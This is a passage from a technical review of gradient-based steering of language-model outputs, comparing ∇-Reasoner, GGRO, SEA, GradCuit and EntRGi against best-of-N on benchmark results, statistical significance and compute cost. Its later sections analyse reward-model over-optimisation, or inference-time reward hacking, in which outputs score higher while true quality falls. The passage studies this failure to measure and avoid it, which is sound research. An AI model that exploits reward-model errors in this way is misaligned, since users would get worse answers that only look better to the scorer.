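Replacing the gradient with a random direction tests its contribution more directly. If random steps work nearly as well, most of the benefit comes from taking a step at all rather than from the gradient's direction. The experiments on GGRO, SEA and ∇-Reasoner don't include this control, but a related line of work does.

*Seek in the Dark* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentSeek, a method for improving solutions to reasoning problems. It edits a language model's hidden states, in this case the vectors that the final layer turns into logits. The model first writes a solution and grades it from −1 to 0. The program then adjusts the hidden states for an opening part of the solution, such as the first 20%, and turns them back into tokens, and the model writes the rest again. The process repeats until the grade passes a threshold, for at most a set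 number of rounds, typically 10.

LatentSeek uses gradients but never differentiates a reward model. Its update is a policy gradient:

change in hidden state = η · R · ∇ log p(token)

Here η is the step size, R is the grade and p is the probability that the hidden state gives to the token the model has just written. The gradient comes entirely from the language model's final layer. It is only multiplied by the grade, so the grade could come from a program, a person or a closed commercial model. Because R is never positive, every step makes the current tokens less likely, and worse grades produce larger steps. The grade contains no information about which tokens would be better.

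Much of LatentSeek's success may come from trying different solutions until one scores well. In an idealised test, Li and colleagues replaced the model's own score with a check against the correct answer, and accuracy was on average 19.12 points higher than with ordinary step-by-step prompting. With a perfect check, even a random search cannot lower accuracy, because it continues only when the current answer is wrong.

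*GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) moves the edits to a middle layer of the language model, where it inserts a few adjustable vectors between the prompt and the answer. Every token of the answer can attend to these vectors, so the update combines gradients from the whole answer. The update is still a policy gradient, with the reward as a multiplier.

A version of GradCuit that replaced the gradient with random directions was correct 60.6% of the time, averaged over three language models and three reasoning benchmarks, compared with 60.3% for LatentSeek with its reward. The two methods also changed different vectors, so this result doesn't show that LatentSeek would do equally well with random steps.

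A second experiment compared versions of GradCuit on five language models. Ordinary step-by-step prompting gave an average accuracy of 60.5%. Inserting the extra vectors without changing them raised this to 62.0%, moving them in random directions raised it to 64.2%, and following the gradient raised it to 66.6%. The gradient therefore accounted for 2.4 of the 6.1 points gained, a small but consistent effect. Following the gradient beat moving in random directions in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark and tied in the other.

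Yu and colleagues attribute the success of random steps to the new lines of reasoning these steps open up. Selection may also contribute. If GradCuit, like LatentSeek, stops once the grade is high enough, the random version still uses the reward to decide when a solution is acceptable.

These figures can't be applied to SEA or ∇-Reasoner, because a reward model's derivative contains information about individual tokens that a policy gradient lacks. The derivative might outperform random directions by much more than 2.4 points, or by less if it is mostly noise. A control with random steps would take little compute, since it needs no backward pass through the reward model.

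## Answer quality and computing cost in benchmark comparisons

A developer choosing a decoding method needs to know how much it improves answers and how much computing it takes. ∇-Reasoner, GGRO and SEA all beat the unsteered model on the benchmarks in their papers, often by a wide margin. Sampling several answers and picking one is a harder baseline to beat, since it also improves answers a lot, and it needs no gradient.

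### ∇-Reasoner on mathematics problems

Wang and colleagues tested ∇-Reasoner on MATH-500, 83 AMC competition problems, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a harder competition with 30 problems a year. Their baselines include best-of-8 and a majority vote over eight samples, which picks the most common final answer and so doesn't need a reward model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

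| Base model | Method | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Greedy | 43.8 | 33.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| | Majority of 8 | 69.8 | 49.4 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| | Best-of-8 | 70.2 | 50.1 | 22.5 | 13.3 |
| | ∇-Reasoner | 71.0 | 51.5 | 23.3 | 15.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Greedy | 71.2 | 43.0 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| | Majority of 8 | 76.6 | 55.5 | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| | Best-of-8 | 77.8 | 55.9 | 22.5 | 18.3 |
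| | ∇-Reasoner | 80.4 | 56.8 | 26.6 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Greedy | 40.6 | 19.3 | – | – |
| | Majority of 8 | 54.8 | 25.7 | – | – |
| | Best-of-8 | 52.2 | 26.1 | – | – |
| | ∇-Reasoner | 55.8 | 28.9 | – | – |

With the instruction-tuned Qwen model, ∇-Reasoner solved 80.4% of MATH-500, compared with 77.8% for best-of-8 and 71.2% for greedy decoding. With the plain Qwen model, ∇-Reasoner's gain over greedy decoding was much larger, at 27.2 points, but majority voting gained 26.0 points without using a gradient or a reward model.

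On AIME25, majority voting scored highest with both Qwen models, contrary to Wang and colleagues' claim that ∇-Reasoner outperforms every other inference-time method they tried. On MATH-500 with the instruction-tuned Qwen model, a tree-search method called RAP scored 80.2%, within one question of ∇-Reasoner.

After training on 35,000 problems with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, the plain Qwen model solved 70.8% of MATH-500 and 52.8% of AMC, about the same as ∇-Reasoner did without training. This fits the idea that steering can substitute for reinforcement learning, but majority voting also came within 1 point of GRPO on MATH-500.

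### Which leads survive sampling error

Wang and colleagues ran MATH-500 once. For a method with accuracy p on 500 questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/500), or about 1.8 points at 80%. For the difference between ∇-Reasoner and best-of-8 with the instruction-tuned Qwen model, it is

√(0.804 · 0.196/500 + 0.778 · 0.222/500) ≈ 2.6 points

∇-Reasoner's lead over best-of-8 is 2.6 points, or one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Its lead over greedy decoding is 9.2 points, more than three standard errors. With the other two models, its leads over greedy decoding are also far too large to be chance, while its leads over best-of-8, 0.8 and 3.6 points, could easily be chance.

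This calculation is too cautious because it treats the methods as if they had answered different questions. A paired test uses only the questions that one method got right and the other got wrong. ∇-Reasoner answered 402 questions correctly and best-of-8 answered 389. The difference of 13 would be significant at the usual 5% level if the methods disagreed on at most 43 questions, for example if only ∇-Reasoner was right on 28 and only best-of-8 was right on 15. Wang and colleagues give only the totals, so a reader can't run this test. Other researchers record the outcome of each problem for this purpose, as in *KACE* (2026), a study of prompts for mathematical reasoning.

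The AIME results are much noisier. Each percentage comes from four runs on 30 problems, or 120 answers, so majority voting's lead of 22.5% to 20.0% on AIME25 is 27 correct answers against 24. Because the runs reuse the same problems, the standard error of each score is between 3.7 points (if all 120 answers were independent) and 7.3 points (if every run gave the same answers). Neither ∇-Reasoner's loss on AIME25 nor its small win on AIME24 is strong evidence about which method is better. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) averages 32 runs on AIME 2025 to reduce this variance.

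The results are more convincing together than individually. ∇-Reasoner beats best-of-8 in all ten combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.0 points on average. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, the probability of ∇-Reasoner winning all ten would be about 1 in 1,000. The real probability is higher because the comparisons share questions and two of the models are closely related, but ∇-Reasoner is probably a little more accurate than best-of-8. It beats majority voting in eight of the ten combinations, which is weaker evidence.

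A different reward model might close a gap of this size. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) ran best-of-8 on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and a reward model specialised for mathematics. Accuracy rose from 75.0% with greedy decoding to 81.0%, slightly above ∇-Reasoner's 80.4%. Their own method, in which the model repeatedly criticises and corrects eight solutions before a majority vote, reached 81.6% without a reward model.

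These scores aren't strictly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, partly because it is unclear which model they used. They list Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, for their main results, but the mathematics version for their timing test and their comparison of reward models. Their greedy score of 71.2% doesn't show which model they used, since it is a little below what other groups report for either one. Bilal and colleagues got 75.0% with the mathematics version, and Yu and colleagues got 73.0% with the general one. Wang and colleagues' limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may have lowered their scores.

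### Model calls, operations and seconds

Wang and colleagues also present ∇-Reasoner as needing less computation than best-of-8, with up to 40.2% fewer model calls. That figure depends on how they count calls. Writing a 500-token draft takes 500 calls, because the model produces one token at a time. A gradient step sends all 500 tokens through a network together, and they count this forward pass as one call, even though it does the arithmetic for 500 tokens. The backward pass then adds roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

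The reason for this measure is that a graphics processor can handle all the tokens of a finished draft in parallel, so one pass over the draft may take about as long as generating one token. Some of the saving comes from reusing drafts rather than from gradients, because best-of-8 writes eight full answers from scratch. The largest saving, 40.2%, was with instruction-tuned models, compared with about 10% for base models.

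Counting arithmetic operations gives the opposite result. On the 83 AMC problems, ∇-Reasoner used 2.46 × 10^17 operations, about 26 times the 9.54 × 10^15 used by best-of-8. It also took slightly longer, 152 seconds compared with 136. Generating text took 106 of the 152 seconds, and gradient steps took the other 46.

A 26-fold increase in arithmetic can add so little time because text generation leaves most of a processor's arithmetic capacity idle. To produce one token, the processor has to read the model's weights from memory, but it does relatively little arithmetic with them. A pass over a full draft uses each weight hundreds of times. The published figures work out to roughly 5 × 10^15 operations per second for the gradient steps, more than 70 times the rate for best-of-8's text generation.

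The timing test was idealised. Wang and colleagues recorded how much generation and gradient work each method needed, then replayed the work in large batches on eight H200 processors. In real use, the program has to finish the gradient steps at one position before it can write the next draft. Current software for serving language models doesn't handle this alternation well, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it needs more engineering. The idle capacity may not be available either, since a busy provider can fill it with other users' requests. The extra arithmetic would then add time and expense.

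The number of samples best-of-N should get in a fair comparison therefore depends on how computing is measured. Best-of-N could draw about nine samples per problem in ∇-Reasoner's 152 seconds, but about 200 with the same number of operations. Wang and colleagues show that ∇-Reasoner is more accurate than best-of-N and majority voting at every budget of model calls they tried, but they don't compare accuracy at equal numbers of operations. For now, the claim that ∇-Reasoner needs less computing holds only when computing is measured in model calls.

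### GGRO on helpfulness and multiple-choice questions

Lin and Zhang compared GGRO with best-of-64, a baseline that needs much more computation than best-of-8, and with other score-only methods. They measured helpfulness on 150 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used in the steering, rated each answer from 1 to 10. They tested reasoning on 100 questions from ARC-Challenge and 210 from MMLU-Pro.

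| Base model | Method | Helpfulness | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Unsteered | 8.03 | 84.0% | 44.1% |
| | Rejection sampling | 8.57 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
| | Best-of-64 | 8.67 | 92.8% | 52.5% |
| | GGRO | 8.75 | 94.3% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Unsteered | 7.66 | 80.0% | 39.5% |
| | Rejection sampling | 8.13 | 86.0% | 43.8% |
| | Best-of-64 | 8.11 | 86.0% | 44.2% |
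| | GGRO | 8.11 | 86.0% | 44.6% |

(Rejection sampling draws answers until one passes a test based on its reward.)

With the 8-billion-parameter model, GGRO scores higher than no steering by 0.72 points on helpfulness and about 10 points on each reasoning test. It is practically level with the best score-only method, leading by one or two questions each on ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro. With the 3-billion-parameter model, rejection sampling is slightly ahead on helpfulness, and chunk-level beam search, which extends several partial answers at once, leads on ARC-Challenge with 87.5%.

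Direct comparisons of answers gave similar results. Gemini preferred GGRO's answer to best-of-64's on 68 prompts, preferred best-of-64's on 67 and called 15 a tie. GGRO won 57.3% of comparisons with the unsteered 8-billion-parameter model and lost 30.0%. It won only 48.0% of comparisons with the unsteered 3-billion-parameter model and lost 46.7%, even though its average rating was 0.45 points higher. The smaller model's gain in helpfulness may therefore depend on how the judge compares the answers.

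Lin and Zhang report standard deviations of 0.4 to 2.5 points over four random seeds for the reasoning tests. These figures understate the uncertainty because they don't include variation from the choice of questions. For MMLU-Pro, a sample of 210 questions gives a standard error of about 3.4 points. The comparison omits majority voting, a natural baseline for multiple-choice questions that did well in the tests of ∇-Reasoner.

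The advantage in speed is easier to see, at least for long answers. Lin and Zhang measured total time for 100 prompts with the 8-billion-parameter model, in minutes:

| Method | HH-RLHF | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 99.8 | 339.8 | 566.7 |
| CARDS | 92.4 | 285.9 | 528.3 |
| Best-of-64 | 200.7 | 1,091.7 | 1,293.3 |
| GGRO | 252.2 | 273.7 | 366.7 |

On the two reasoning tests, GGRO was about four times as fast as best-of-64 and faster than every other method timed. On HH-RLHF it was 26% slower than best-of-64 and took more than twice as long as rejection sampling. The difference comes mainly from the lower entropy threshold for helpfulness prompts, which makes GGRO intervene more often.

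Best-of-64 is also easy to beat on speed. If best-of-N's running time is proportional to the number of samples, it could draw 16 samples on ARC-Challenge and 18 on MMLU-Pro in the time GGRO takes. These smaller samples might be just as accurate as best-of-64, because best-of-N's accuracy eventually fell as samples were added in another of Lin and Zhang's experiments.

Memory is a smaller concern. GGRO's memory use peaked at 33 GB on HH-RLHF, compared with 29 GB for CARDS and rejection sampling, so the backward pass added about 4 GB. Best-of-64 used 35 GB, but only because Lin and Zhang ran eight samples at a time to speed it up. Running fewer would take longer but need less memory.

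### The conflict over SEA

Yuan and colleagues report that SEA raises truthfulness and mathematics scores for every model they tested. When Lin and Zhang ran SEA as a baseline, its answers were less helpful than those generated without steering. The table shows results from both groups. Helpfulness is Gemini's rating out of 10, and the other scores are percentages.

| Tested by | Base model | Test | Unsteered | Best-of-64 | SEA |
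|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B | TruthfulQA | 62 | 72 | 76 |
| | Llama 3.2, 1B Instruct | TruthfulQA | 72 | 77 | 89 |
| | | GSM8K | 32.0 | 57.0 | 58.0 |
| | | MATH | 27.5 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Lin and Zhang | Llama 3.1, 8B Instruct | Helpfulness | 8.03 | 8.67 | 7.34 |
| | | ARC-Challenge | 84.0 | 92.8 | 87.8 |
| | | MMLU-Pro | 44.1 | 52.5 | 49.9 |
| | Llama 3.2, 3B Instruct | Helpfulness | 7.66 | 8.11 | 6.89 |
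| | | ARC-Challenge | 80.0 | 86.0 | 76.0 |
| | | MMLU-Pro | 39.5 | 44.2 | 30.7 |

The results partly agree, since SEA raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on both of Lin and Zhang's reasoning tests, but it lowered all three of the 3-billion-parameter model's scores. Gemini also rated GGRO's answers above SEA's in 64.7% of comparisons with the larger model and 60.7% with the smaller one.

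Some of the original gains are uncertain because the tests were small, with 100 questions for TruthfulQA and 200 for each mathematics test. On MATH, SEA's improvement from 27.5% to 32.0% is nine more correct answers, about one standard error. Its improvement on GSM8K is much too large to be chance, but best-of-64 scored within two questions of SEA. On TruthfulQA, SEA beat the unsteered model by 14 to 19 points with all four models in the main tests, which is good evidence of a real effect. Its lead over the strongest baseline was 0 to 4 points.

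The best-of-N baseline on MATH also seems flawed. A single unsteered answer had an average reward of 6.19, while the best of eight had an average of 4.84. Picking the highest reward out of eight samples can't lower the average reward if all the answers come from the same distribution. The eight sampled answers were therefore probably worse on average than the unsteered ones, perhaps because the program drew them at a higher temperature. Best-of-8's accuracy, 19.5%, was also lower than the unsteered model's. SEA's lead over best-of-N on MATH may be due more to how Yuan and colleagues sampled the baseline's answers than to gradients.

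Differences in settings don't fully explain the poor results in the re-run. Lin and Zhang used the same learning rates as Yuan and colleagues and report a grid search over each baseline's settings. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they used a different reward model, whose scores may have a different scale, so a reward weight that suited the original reward model could have been too strong. But for the 3-billion-parameter model, they used the same reward model as Yuan and colleagues, and the results were worse.

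The number of chains may have mattered more. Lin and Zhang describe SEA as starting from one answer, whereas Yuan and colleagues start from four. In the ablations, a single chain gave fewer truthful answers, which could explain part of the gap between SEA and the other methods. But a single chain still beat the unsteered model, so the number of chains doesn't explain why SEA would score below that model.

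Instruction tuning alone doesn't explain the conflict either. Yuan and colleagues found some of their largest gains with an instruction-tuned model of 1 billion parameters.

The two groups measured different things, though. On TruthfulQA, one classifier checks whether an answer is true and another whether it is informative. On GSM8K and MATH, only the final answer counts. None of these tests penalises clumsy writing, while Gemini rated the whole answer. Lin and Zhang blame SEA's low ratings on incoherent text, and the sample answers in Yuan and colleagues' paper support this explanation. In one, the steered 8-billion-parameter model correctly denies that reindeer can fly, then adds that they "have a natural adaptations, for the snow and ice". Another lists "other household, cleaning or yard cleaning tools" among the uses of a broomstick. The unsteered answers to the same questions are shorter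 and grammatical.

Yuan and colleagues measure diversity with a score based on how rarely an answer repeats sequences of two, three or four words. SEA gets the highest or joint-highest score with every model, but garbled text can also score very well on this measure.

One of their tests does conflict directly with the re-run. GPT-4 compared answers to HH-RLHF prompts with the preferred answers in the dataset. SEA won 83.33% of these comparisons and the unsteered model won 66.67%. The percentages would fit a sample of only 60 prompts, which would make the difference ten prompts. The base model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, so its answers probably had more room for improvement than those of Lin and Zhang's unsteered model, which already had an average rating of 8.03 out of 10.

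SEA can probably correct serious faults in an answer, but it damages the writing as it does so. That may be worthwhile if the original answer is false, but not if a well-trained assistant has already written a good one. The re-run also found lower reasoning accuracy with the 3-billion-parameter model, so the damage isn't always limited to style. Both groups were testing their own method against rivals, so a third group would need to run SEA on the same models with one and four chains to settle the matter. Wang and colleagues, who also have a competing method, call optimising whole sequences "notoriously unstable", but they didn't test SEA.

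SEA's speed is similar to best-of-64's. With an 8-billion-parameter base model on two A100 processors, Yuan and colleagues measured 9.2 seconds per answer for SEA with four chains of 50 steps, 5.8 seconds for SEA with 10 steps, and 7.3 seconds for best-of-64. SEA needed 48 GB of memory on each processor, while best-of-64 needed 28 GB.

Running times from different papers are hardly comparable. On HH-RLHF, best-of-64 took about two minutes per answer in Lin and Zhang's tests, roughly 16 times as long as in Yuan and colleagues' tests. Lin and Zhang used one slower processor and a larger reward model, and the prompts and software also differed.

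### Newer and larger models

All of these tests used open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, except one of SEA on Llama 2 13B Chat. Yuan and colleagues report that 83% of the model's answers on TruthfulQA were truthful with SEA, compared with 76% for best-of-64 and 73% without steering. On GSM8K, accuracy was 55% with SEA, 46% with best-of-64 and 32% without steering. Both leads over best-of-64 are larger than SEA's lead with the 1-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on GSM8K, so the benefit doesn't obviously disappear as models grow. But Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is weak by current standards.

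Small models have since scored well above the results in these comparisons. Hua, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compare to Correct*, tested Qwen3-1.7B, which can write out long reasoning before it answers. With a majority vote over 32 samples, it solved 47.3% of AIME25, more than twice the 20.0% that ∇-Reasoner reached with a model four times its size. Qwen3-4B reached 76.0% when the program picked the answer in which the model was most confident. On MATH-500, Yu and colleagues measured 87.2% for an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B without steering, compared with 80.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model with ∇-Reasoner. Switching to a newer base model therefore improves accuracy on mathematics problems far more than adding a reward gradient does.

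Gradients might still help newer models. The closest evidence comes from GradCuit, which uses a policy gradient rather than a reward gradient. Yu and colleagues found that it raised the Qwen3-4B model's MATH-500 score from 87.2% to 91.8%. A score-only method, which kept the sample that the model itself graded highest, reached 90.0%. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GradCuit added only 1 point, from 79.2% to 80.2%.

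Wang and colleagues say that ∇-Reasoner could refine the long solutions of reasoning-trained models, but leave this to future work. Testing it would be demanding because such solutions can run to tens of thousands of tokens, far more than the answers in their experiments, and every gradient step would have to process the whole draft. Lin and Zhang did test GGRO with Qwen3-8B, but only on harmful requests. There appear to be no independent replications of ∇-Reasoner or GGRO, so the evidence that either one beats best-of-N comes entirely from its own developers.

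## Over-optimisation of the reward model

Most of the benchmark results compare methods at a single setting. A developer who sees that some steering helps may want to try more samples, more gradient steps or a larger weight on the reward. The reward model's score will usually keep rising. Answer quality often rises too at first, but it can level off and then fall, sometimes below where it started.

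### Why quality can fall while the score rises

An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers favours both kinds, so the chosen answer is usually worse than its score suggests. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

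Selecting answers by their reward-model scores can improve quality even when the model overrates the selected answers. Suppose each score is the answer's quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores higher than another is then better by half the difference, on average, so stricter selection keeps raising quality half as fast as it raises the scores. Quality falls only when the errors are worst among the highest-scoring answers.

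For example, let an answer's quality equal the percentile of its score, from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% of answers are worthless. Perhaps they state invented facts in a confident tone that the reward model likes. Best-of-N then gives an average quality of N/(N+1) · 0.95^(N+1):

| Samples (N) | Average percentile of the score | Average quality | KL divergence from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
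| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 3.17 |

The reward model ranks 95% of the answers perfectly but scores the other 5%, which are worthless, above all the good ones. With 64 samples, the chance of drawing at least one worthless answer is 96%, so best-of-64 returns a worthless answer 96% of the time.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured curves of this kind in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings on the necessary scale would have cost too much, so they let a 6-billion-parameter reward model stand in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised against the smaller ones and checked the results with the large one. For best-of-N, the gain in quality followed

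d · (a − b · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the formula was d · (a − b · log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models could take more optimisation before quality dropped. The language models in these experiments are old, but later studies, including that of Khalaf and colleagues, still use the same design.

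### When decline is inevitable

Khalaf and colleagues define over-optimisation for any method in which increasing a setting, such as the number of samples, raises both the average score and the KL divergence. Reward hacking occurs if, beyond some value of the setting, true quality stays below its level at that value while the score and the divergence keep rising. The largest such value is the hacking threshold, which is four samples in the example.

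Khalaf and colleagues prove in their main theorem that average quality under best-of-N follows one of four patterns: it rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls throughout. The theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", is too strong, since steady improvement is one of the four cases.

As N grows, the output of best-of-N approaches the answers that the reward model scores highest. If those answers are worse than the average best-of-N output at some smaller N, quality must eventually fall. But if the reward model ranks the top answers correctly, quality may not fall at all.

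The theorem as printed is also too broad, because it allows any bounded measure of quality. If quality is 0.5 for the lower half of the scores, 1 for the next 40%, 0 for the next 9% and 1 for the top 1%, then average quality is 0.66 with one sample, 0.70 with two, 0.29 with 25 and 0.99 with 500, so the curve changes direction twice. The result holds for best-of-N if quality itself changes direction at most once as the score rises. This assumption is reasonable for many reward models, but nobody can check it from the scores alone.

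Under the same assumption, the result also holds for exact sampling from the KL-regularised optimum as the weight on the reward grows. SEA and ∇-Reasoner approximate this sampling, so they could over-optimise even if they did it perfectly. The theorem doesn't cover their gradient procedures, because it assumes that an answer's chance of selection depends only on its score and its base probability. A gradient method is also more likely to select answers that lie along its path.

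### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues also offer a way to stop near the peak. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a set of answers with two scores each, one from the reward model and one from a more trusted source, such as a stronger judge that is too expensive for everyday use. It replaces each reward-model score with its percentile u, then looks for the N at which the slope of average true quality is zero:

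∫ q(u) · (1 + N · ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

where q(u) is the true quality at percentile u. In the example with the worthless 5%, the solution is 3.94, which rounds to four samples.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which picks one of the N answers with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). The best λ is the one at which score and true quality have zero covariance among the returned answers, so that a higher score no longer predicts a better answer.

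Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relation between score and quality for the highest-scoring ones. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-N had about 10% higher true reward than plain best-of-N from roughly 50 samples onwards. They then trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, sometimes with 25% noise in the labels. With some of these models, true reward showed the familiar rise and fall. Where the small model disagreed with the large one throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which means ignoring the reward model.

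A developer could tune a gradient method in a similar way, but it would take more work. HedgeTune can calculate the result for every N from one fixed pool of answers. A gradient method writes new text for each number of steps, so the developer has to generate and judge a new set of answers each time.

### What gradients change

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N over-optimises when N is large. But best-of-N draws only N samples, so no answer can become more than N times as likely as it is under the base model. If the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.1 on the base model's answers, it is therefore at most 0.1 · √N on best-of-N's answers, which is 0.2 for four samples and 0.8 for 64.

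Unlike best-of-N, gradient methods can produce an answer that the base model would write once in a billion attempts, and the reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers is very weak evidence of its accuracy there. The gradient can also lead directly to answers that the reward model scores wrongly, while best-of-N finds one only if the base model happens to write it.

KL divergence gives a rough idea of the difference. For best-of-N over whole answers, it is at most

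log N − (N − 1)/N

which is 3.17 nats for N = 64. The limit grows so slowly that even 60,000 samples allow only about 10 nats. For SEA, Yuan and colleagues tracked one answer of about 50 tokens to a harmful request. By the last iteration, the KL divergence between the original and optimised logits was around 5 nats at most positions and close to 8 at some of the later ones. Best-of-64's 3.17 nats, divided evenly over 50 positions, would be about 0.06 nats each.

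The two figures aren't directly comparable. The best-of-N figure describes a distribution over whole answers. Calculating the equivalent for SEA would mean comparing next-token distributions after the same preceding text, adding up the divergences over all positions, and averaging over many steered answers. Yuan and colleagues instead compared two sets of logits for a single answer. Those logits also don't fully determine the output, because SEA then applies its shortlist and rewrites the text.

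Much of SEA's divergence may also have no effect on the output. At the first position, the token that gained the most probability, "However", gained only 0.24 percentage points. The divergence there was about 5 nats, which probably means that the probability spread thinly over hundreds of tokens. Most of them could not appear in the answer because the shortlist held only ten.

The contrast still suggests that SEA can move much further from the base model than best-of-N can with any practical number of samples. Over-optimising the reward by accident is hard with best-of-N, but SEA depends on its settings and shortlist to keep the text where the reward model is reliable.

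### EntRGi with more gradient steps

Tejaswi and colleagues ran the most detailed test of over-optimisation with reward gradients. They had EntRGi take from one to five gradient steps before each new token, with reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The table shows their published scores, averaged over the three reward models.

| Steps | Reward-Bench-2: reward | Judge | JudgeBench: reward | Judge | RM-Bench: reward | Judge |
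|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.05 | 4.28 | 4.31 | 3.96 | 7.55 | 4.08 |
| 2 | 6.22 | 4.27 | 4.44 | 3.96 | 7.68 | 4.11 |
| 3 | 6.52 | 4.26 | 4.66 | 4.02 | 7.89 | 4.08 |
| 4 | 6.66 | 4.30 | 4.82 | 3.96 | 8.05 | 4.12 |
| 5 | 6.79 | 4.31 | 4.61 | 3.96 | 7.94 | 4.03 |

Beyond four steps, the external judge's score falls by 0.09 on RM-Bench, on a scale from 1 to 5, and hardly changes on the other two benchmarks. Tejaswi and colleagues write that the score "collapses", which is much too strong a word for changes this small, and they take the drop as a sign of over-optimisation.

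The fall on RM-Bench doesn't fit the definition of over-optimisation either, because the reward falls too, from 8.05 to 7.94. The fifth step seems to make the optimisation less effective. JudgeBench comes closer to the expected pattern between three and four steps, where the reward rises by 0.15 and the judge's score falls by 0.06, but a drop that small could be noise.

On Reward-Bench-2, going from one gradient step per token to five raises the reward by 0.74 but the judge's score by only 0.03. The extra steps bring almost no benefit there, but they don't appear to do harm. It is unknown whether ten or twenty steps would. Five steps per token is already a lot of optimisation, since an answer of 128 tokens takes 640 gradient steps.

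### GGRO and best-of-N with more computation

Lin and Zhang tested GGRO on validation questions from MMLU-Pro, using one to eight versions of each segment. They also ran best-of-N with 2 to 48 samples and plotted the accuracy and reward of both methods against running time. With more running time, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing, which is a clear case of over-optimisation. GGRO's accuracy rose throughout, and its reward increased moderately and then levelled off.

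Lin and Zhang conclude that GGRO is more resistant to reward hacking. They argue that it compares only a few candidates at a time, so it seldom reaches the extreme scores where the reward model is least reliable. But the effect of these choices accumulates over an answer. Picking the best of eight sampled segments allows a KL divergence of up to 1.2 nats, and doing so ten times allows up to 12, compared with 2.9 for best-of-48 over whole answers.

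Another explanation is that GGRO's accuracy held steady only because it optimised the reward less and never reached the level at which best-of-N's accuracy began to fall. The test compared the two methods at equal running time, not equal reward, and GGRO's reward levelled off while best-of-N's kept rising. This plateau may have occurred because GGRO's later attempts can repeat earlier ones.

The range was also short, with a maximum of eight versions for GGRO, and best-of-N's accuracy was still improving at its smallest sample sizes too. The full MMLU-Pro validation set has only 70 questions, so each question changes the accuracy by more than one percentage point.

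### SEA's comparison with best-of-N

Yuan and colleagues compared SEA with best-of-N on two measures, KL divergence and win rate according to three language models that played no part in the steering:

| Method | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate: DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Qwen-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 1.20 | 73% | 71% | 66% |
| Best-of-64 | 3.17 | 75% | 73% | 69% |
| Best-of-128 | 3.86 | 76% | 75% | 71% |
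| Best-of-256 | 4.55 | 76% | 75% | 71% |
| SEA | 3.91 | 93% | 90% | 91% |

SEA's win rates are far higher, and its KL divergence is close to that of best-of-128. Yuan and colleagues conclude that SEA suffers no more from reward hacking than best-of-N does.

The win rates are good evidence that SEA's rewards reflected some real quality in this test. The KL comparison is much weaker evidence. All the best-of-N values match the formula log N − (N − 1)/N to two decimals, so they are theoretical limits, not measurements. SEA's 3.91 must come from a different calculation, which Yuan and colleagues don't describe. If it refers to whole answers, it is hard to reconcile with 5 to 8 nats at each position. If it is an average per position, it isn't comparable with the best-of-N values.

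The test also can't show whether SEA's performance peaks and then declines, because it includes only one setting of SEA. To look for a decline, Yuan and colleagues would have needed to judge SEA's answers after different numbers of steps, such as 10, 50, 200 and 1,000. Best-of-N's win rates level off by 256 samples but don't clearly fall, so the baseline showed little over-optimisation for SEA to avoid.

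The mathematics results give SEA some further support. On MATH, going from 8 to 64 samples raised best-of-N's average reward from 4.84 to 7.41, but it solved seven fewer of the 200 problems. SEA had a much higher reward, 10.83, and still solved twice as many problems as best-of-64. The best-of-N baseline seems flawed, but a higher reward didn't make SEA less accurate here.

The strongest hint of over-optimisation is that Lin and Zhang measured lower helpfulness ratings for SEA than for no steering at all. If SEA raised the reward in that test, it could have optimised well past the point where ratings peak. But Lin and Zhang don't report its rewards there, so the damage might instead come from turning the optimised logits back into text.

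### A comparison at equal reward

None of these tests applied equal optimisation pressure to the methods it compared. A fairer test would compare the judge's scores for a gradient method and best-of-N at the same reward. If the gradient method exploits the reward model's errors more than best-of-N does, its answers should get lower scores.

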